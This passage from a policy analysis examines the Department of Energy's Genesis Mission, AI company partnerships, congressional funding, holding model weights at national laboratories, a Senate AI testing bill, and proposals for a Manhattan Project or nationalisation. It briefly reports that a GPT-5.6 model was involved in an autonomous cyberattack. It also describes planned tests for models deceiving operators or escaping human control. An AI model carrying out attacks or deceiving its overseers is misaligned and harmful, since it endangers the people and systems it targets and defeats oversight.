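Critics can fairly say that this arrangement makes DOE a customer of the AI companies rather than a leader in AI. DOE may be in a weaker position than a paying customer, because it depends on donated credits and can't threaten to take its money elsewhere. The credits will also run out, and once hundreds of teams have built their work around one company's model, DOE will have to pay for access or help them switch to another.

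The reply is that DOE now has access to several of the best general models without paying to train them, and the companies will pay to replace them. The companies' $2.5 billion is slightly more than one year of funding under the failed DOE AI Act. For most researchers this arrangement is plainly the better deal, and it would remain so even if DOE had to start paying for part of the access.

But credits are worth less than the same sum in cash. DOE cannot use them to hire data engineers, repair instruments or keep laboratories open, and it is short of money for these things. Gil told Wilkinson that "a huge amount of effort" was still needed to prepare existing datasets for AI. A company's tokens can help clean data, but someone who knows how the experiment worked still has to check the result.

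The terms for data matter more than the word "customer". The partnerships could remove Rick Stevens's main reason for a government model by letting companies train on DOE's scientific data. If a company may use the data to improve the model it sells, DOE and every other customer get a better model next year, and the company keeps the profit. If DOE confines the data to copies of the model that it controls, it keeps its advantage but must arrange the extra training itself. The order requires the Secretary to set rules on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, and those rules will strongly affect which side gains more. IFP similarly argues that the partnerships are worthwhile if federally funded scientists learn from industry and use its resources, but much less so if DOE simply hands over money, data and expertise.

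### Too many goals, too little money

IFP supports the programme but thinks that DOE has given it too much to do. When IFP wrote its analysis, there were 26 challenges, ranging from fusion power to digitising old nuclear records, and the March competition listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched them. DOE is also trying to do two different jobs. A platform for all scientists has to connect data and equipment across the laboratories, whereas a project to speed up nuclear clean-up needs a few specialists and the records of particular sites. IFP advises DOE to choose a handful of goals with results that the public can check. It says the nuclear energy challenge is a good example, which aims to double the speed of reactor schedules and cut operating costs by more than half.

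DOE has since lengthened the list instead, adding seven challenges and a set of goals in quantum computing. A long list has a political advantage, as IFP acknowledges, because a shorter one would favour some laboratories, and members of Congress from the other states might then oppose the funding. Gil defends the list by describing Genesis as "a decade-long endeavor", which explains the ambition but does not help DOE choose between goals this year. When a House committee asked him in December 2025 how to judge success, he named computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. Only the third comes close to the kind of result IFP wants, and DOE could do well on the other three without producing practical benefits such as lower electricity bills.

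IFP also wants DOE to show what each new model would add before paying for it, because companies have led in AI for science. Good reasons might be that anyone could download the model, that building it would train scientists, or that it would draw on knowledge found only in the laboratories. IFP does not think companies' general models are enough, and expects many of the challenges to need specialised ones. Gil argued for building them, telling the committee that data carefully prepared for each field would take AI beyond language and code to physics, chemistry and engineering. His argument, like Stevens's similar one, is weaker now that a general model has done so well on *TheoPhysEval*.

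On computing, IFP compares DOE's resources with more than $100 billion of industry investment in new data centres, and suggests that the department may do better as a coordinator that takes on early risks than as "a standalone leader". Gil largely accepts the premise. He told Wilkinson, "We are limited by funding," which he gave as the reason partnerships matter. He still wants the government to have more computers of its own, and Tech Policy Press reports that he has been particularly vocal about the gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity.

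Critics also say that Genesis takes money from the rest of science. Representative Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, welcomed the programme in December 2025 but told Gil that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science, ended billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists". Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be part of a wider research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work. According to Zhang, Gil rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds.

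His denial and the complaint may both be partly true. IFP's tracing of the money does not show that DOE cancelled any grant to pay for Genesis. But when a new programme draws on a regular budget that is barely growing, other work must eventually get less money, even if officials never move funds directly between projects. DOE could settle much of the argument by publishing what each research programme spent before and after the order.

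### What Congress has done

Congress has so far given Genesis more encouragement than money. Eight days after Trump signed the order, Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill to make it permanent. The House of Representatives' *GENESIS Act* (2025) has a single operative sentence, which would give the order "the force and effect of law". In his office's *Rep. Kennedy Introduces GENESIS Act to Accelerate Scientific Discovery Through Artificial Intelligence*, Kennedy said that the bill "empowers our National Laboratories" to combine AI, data and researchers. The bill would protect the programme from a later president, who can revoke an order but not a law. However, it authorises no money, and it would write the whole order into law, including the clause that makes everything depend on appropriations.

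Early in 2026, AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* listed only two co-sponsors for the bill, both Republicans, and no action since its introduction. In June, Gil was still asking for a bipartisan law and more research money, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Kennedy's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

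The main dispute over money concerns a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum at DOE. The White House requested $1.2 billion for it in fiscal 2027, partly to build new AI supercomputers, but appropriators in both chambers refused. The House committee's bill funds only two of the six new accounts that the administration wanted, and this office is not one of them, Taxpayers for Common Sense reports. The bill would increase support for AI and Genesis within the Office of Science, according to a House Appropriations Committee summary, but the office's total budget would rise by 1.5% from 2026, or $125 million, to $8.525 billion. AGU (2026) notes that the committee also asked for more detail on what Genesis will cost and what infrastructure it needs.

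The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November. According to Wilkinson, the draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices. This ceiling would limit both the programme and how much DOE can take from other research to pay for it. The amount is close to what DOE requested for AI in fiscal 2025, before Genesis existed.

As of early December, neither chamber's plan is law, and DOE and the laboratories are operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap. Congress cleared the stopgap on 1 September (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), and it expires at midnight on 11 December. Lawmakers must pass a full budget or another stopgap by then to avoid a lapse in funding. Even if they accept the Senate's figure in full, Genesis will have to fund 33 challenges with about a fifth of the annual sum that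 the DOE AI Act would have authorised.

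## Holding model weights at the laboratories and running a Manhattan Project for AI

A laboratory can hold frontier models without building them. DOE already runs a copy of a company's model at Los Alamos and is arranging to lease land at several other sites for private data centres. No government facility holds the only copy of a leading company's model, although that arrangement would do most to prevent theft.

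### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced its agreement with OpenAI on 30 January 2025. OpenAI promised the three NNSA laboratories "o1 or another o-series model" in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). It said that work on nuclear security would involve a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. OpenAI therefore kept some influence over how the government uses the model.

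In May 2025, OpenAI representatives accompanied by armed guards brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. After the laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to its classified network, weapons researchers could use the model alongside secret data. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests before stopping in 1992, and the laboratory now relies on records of those tests and on simulation to check that its weapons still work. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the model.

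The move cut off a number of open research projects, which Vox gives as one big reason for buying the Mission and Vision supercomputers. One is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

An isolated computer is also harder to keep up to date. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) described the Venado installation in December 2025 without naming a model newer than o3. Los Alamos National Laboratory's August 2026 fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), does not name one either. Kelley's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reported that OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work that same month, through a cloud service with federal security approval. If Venado still runs o3, an official with an ordinary government account may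 now have a better model than a weapons designer using Venado.

The fact sheet also describes a larger ambition to use the laboratory's weapons-test data to build "frontier-class AI models for defense and research". Los Alamos would face the same shortages of computing and staff as any other laboratory that tried this.

The classified network at Los Alamos mainly protects the government's data. It keeps weapons secrets from OpenAI and other outsiders while scientists use the company's model. It does much less to protect OpenAI's weights, because OpenAI has its own copies.

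### Private data centres on DOE land

In April 2025 DOE identified 16 sites where companies might build data centres quickly. It then chose four to offer developers: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). DOE has also announced a partnership at the Portsmouth site in Ohio.

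The Paducah plan is the largest publicly agreed plan for any of the four sites. The investment firm Brookfield is to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and NextEra Energy is to build the power supply, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Private investors are to put in more than $100 billion, and DOE expects construction to finish in 2031. The campus would draw almost as much power as all of OpenAI's computing did at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

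In July 2026, NNSA chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a one-gigawatt data centre, which would run on natural gas at first and later on nuclear power. At Oak Ridge, however, DOE is turning down the proposals it requested for two parcels of land so that it can concentrate on leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, Pounds reported in August in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. DOE has not ruled out using the Oak Ridge land later.

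Paducah and Portsmouth are former uranium enrichment plants, and neither has a national laboratory. DOE's role there is to supply land and help arrange the power. Government ownership of the land does not make a company's model weights safer, and DOE's announcement about Paducah concerns jobs, electricity and investment rather than protection from spies. DOE could use the leases to improve security by requiring tenants to vet their staff and limit who can copy a model out of the building. That would cost DOE far less than running the data centre.

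### Whether moving the weights would make them safer

The security argument for government hosting holds only if model weights need protection from foreign states, the laboratories can provide it, and moving the weights there would work better than improving security at the companies.

The need to protect model weights is real. CSIS notes that FBI officials have warned of Chinese and other state efforts against American AI firms, and that OpenAI has reported breaches aimed at details of its model designs. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights set out five levels of security, ranging from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that reaching the highest level would take much more investment over several years. Weights most need protection while a model is new, since a stolen copy loses value as better models appear.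 Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the AI office at Los Alamos, also pointed out to Vox that much AI development now happens in the open.

It is less clear that the laboratories can provide the protection. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw DOE's science laboratories in the first Trump administration, testified at a February 2025 hearing that the three NNSA laboratories have classified networks with no internet connection and ban employees and visitors from adversary nations (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). He wanted Congress to extend the ban to all 17 laboratories.

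His account of the wider system was much less favorable. He said that Chinese nationals employed at DOE laboratories had stolen inventions and taken them to China, and that, while he was in office, the department found people at one laboratory working with China on nuclear weapons. Senator Tom Cotton said that in a recent year about 8,000 of the laboratories' 40,000 foreign scientists were Chinese or Russian. That figure counts people with some kind of access, not spies, and most of the science they work on is meant for publication. Geraldine Richmond, who held a similar post under President Biden, replied that DOE had strengthened background screening, based controls on each technology's sensitivity, and created an office to review foreign agreements.

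Both accounts can be right. An open laboratory such as Argonne would have to change a great deal before it could guard something China badly wants. The weapons laboratories start from a much stronger position, but CSIS warns that even their isolated networks are not immune to attack and that much of the computing around those networks is less restricted.

People are also a security weakness. Senator Martin Heinrich told the hearing that the administration had just laid off 1,800 DOE employees, including experts with top clearances. The administration was already trying to rehire some of them. Heinrich said financial distress was probably the leading warning sign that a foreign intelligence service could recruit someone.

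The argument is weakest on whether moving the weights is better than protecting them where they are. A company that gives a laboratory a copy still needs others for research and for its customers, and a thief can go after whichever is easiest to reach. If the chance of theft in a given year were, hypothetically, 20% at the company and 1% at the laboratory, and the two were independent, the chance of losing at least one copy would be 1 − (0.80 × 0.99), or 20.8%. With any other numbers, the laboratory's copy would still add to the risk, however slightly.

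Government hosting can therefore reduce theft only if the company gives up its own copies. But the company could not serve the public from a network with no internet connection, and its researchers would need clearances to work on their own model. Richmond said that getting a clearance involves extensive background checks, polygraphs and interviews with neighbours. The clearance requirement would shut out many foreign-born researchers, as it would if a laboratory tried to hire them.

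A more practical version would keep a new model in a guarded facility only until its release, because a stolen copy would be worth most before then. Isolation would also help contain the model. Kelley notes that one of the GPT-5.6 models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack weeks before the government began using them. But the weights exist wherever the company trains the model, so training would also have to happen in the facility. That would require a secure site with computing on the scale planned for Paducah, which no laboratory has.

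For now, it is better to raise security at the companies, because that protects every copy of the model weights they hold. CSIS recommends treating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them federal intelligence about threats and rapid help after an attack. It also observes that as laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to target their partners. However, a company racing its competitors may put off expensive protections. Congress could make these protections compulsory, and experts from the weapons laboratories could help test them.

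### The Senate bill that would send models to DOE

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would give DOE model weights for testing rather than safekeeping. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The bill sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, about a fifth of what Grok 4 used. The Secretary of Energy could propose replacing that threshold, but Congress would have to enact a resolution approving the change. The threshold could therefore become outdated as developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing.

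Besides a model's weights, DOE could request its code, its training data, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. A developer that refused to cooperate, or that deployed a model anyway, would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run, so the duties could begin well before release.

DOE would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would try to defeat each model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those expected from real attackers. They would look for risks such as humans losing control of the model, the model deceiving its operators, and foreign adversaries using it as a weapon. Each developer would get a formal report on the results.

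But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that takes part and hands over what DOE requests meets the bill's condition for deployment even if its model tests badly. DOE could block a model for failing only if Congress passed a later law. Within 360 days, DOE would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing rules. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

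The bill mentions nationalisation once. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The provision would have DOE study the option but would not give it the power to take over a company.

The bill sets no rules for how DOE should store the weights it receives and provides no money for the work. Foreign intelligence services would have an unusually strong reason to steal a collection of every leading company's weights. The bill would let DOE avoid much of this danger by testing models on the companies' own computers and asking for weights only when a test requires them.

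### Three meanings of "Manhattan Project"

Officials often use the phrase "Manhattan Project" simply to convey urgency, as Trump did in the order creating the Genesis Mission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a DOE post on X that called AI "the next Manhattan Project". Another DOE official used "Manhattan Project 2.0" when the department was offering land at Oak Ridge for private data centres, according to Pounds. In this sense the phrase can describe almost any large AI programme. Trump's order gives the laboratories a major role in Genesis, and the comparison does not add to that role.

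A "Manhattan Project for AI" can also mean public money for a race to AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense to give the project's supplies priority. The recommendation did not assign a role to DOE's laboratories, so Congress could carry it out in full without moving any model weights to them.

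The third meaning, a single secret project under government control that brings together the leading researchers and computers, is closest to the wartime original. It would need guarded sites. The weapons laboratories would be obvious candidates, though a military base or a company campus under federal guard might also work. The original project was mostly industrial. According to Vox, most of the work was enriching uranium at Oak Ridge and producing plutonium at Hanford, which the chemical company DuPont largely ran. An AI version would probably also depend on companies for most of the work, with the laboratories providing security and testing.

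### The case for a single state project

Security is the best argument for a Manhattan Project for AI. A state project could train its models inside guarded facilities from the start, so there would be no company copies to steal. It could also pool the computing that competing companies now use for similar experiments, and it could pause for testing without losing ground to an American rival.

Another argument for a government-run project is that it would be under public control, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a company. Gibbons criticises nuclear analogies for AI but thinks they are useful on one point, the danger of giving enormous responsibility to single individuals. She observes that company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people.

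Her comparison also counts against a state project. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Putting frontier AI under the president could concentrate power further, because one person who also commands the armed forces would replace several competing company heads. Secrecy would make abuses harder to notice. According to Common Dreams, wartime secrecy suppressed the objections of scientists on the original Manhattan Project. A state project would need strong oversight from Congress and the courts, which is hard to provide for work that few people are allowed to know about.

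The government would also have to obtain most of what it needed from the companies. During the Manhattan Project, it could bring the physicists together and control the uranium. Poneman (2024) wrote in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are in the private sector. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". The government could hire or conscript the companies' experts, but many might leave rather than work in secret.

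Rivals might respond to a Manhattan Project for AI by racing harder. Fear of a German bomb drove the original project, yet Hitler had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). The American project hastened the arrival of nuclear weapons but was not needed to stop a German one. The case shows that a government can start a race because it has misjudged its rival. It does not show that the United States could safely slow down, because China is a far stronger competitor in AI than Germany was in nuclear weapons. Gibbons concludes that the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a declared race would probably leave it less of both.

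An AI project would also have a vaguer goal than the Manhattan Project did. The physicists at Los Alamos knew what they were trying to build, and a test in July 1945 showed that it worked. No comparable test exists for AGI. The Senate bill defines superintelligence partly as matching or exceeding people "across most domains or tasks", which leaves a lot to judgement. A project without a clear finish could require money and secrecy indefinitely. Tooze (2026) argues more broadly in *Against historic normalization* that historical comparisons comfort people because the stories behind them ended tolerably. The Manhattan Project appeals partly because it succeeded, but its success is not evidence that an AI version would succeed.

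For now, the objections are stronger than the arguments in favor, mainly because a state project would have to take over the companies before it could offer any of its advantages. The objections would weaken if a foreign state repeatedly stole frontier weights, or if a model became too dangerous for any company to hold.

### Nationalising the companies

In 2026 the debate shifted from government laboratories to government ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Senior Trump administration officials had also reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. In June Trump told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA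 hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026).

In his R Street article, Adam Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and shareholdings or profit-sharing "soft". He opposes both, arguing that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and that competition would suffer. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) replies in effect that AI is too dangerous for this approach. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few oligarchs cannot be trusted with it.

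Neither form of nationalisation requires a role for the laboratories. If the government owned half of OpenAI, the weights could stay in the same data centres under the same staff. Public ownership might give taxpayers a share of the profits and officials a vote on the company's decisions, but it would not by itself prevent theft of the weights or give DOE a model to study.

The government can also influence releases without owning shares or holding weights. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI planned to do so, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic had already withdrawn access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a Commerce Department directive. Altman told his staff that OpenAI did not want such limits to become long-term. A clear law on when the government may restrict a model would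 suit the companies better than case-by-case requests, and it would give the public more control over releases than a guarded copy of the weights at Los Alamos does.
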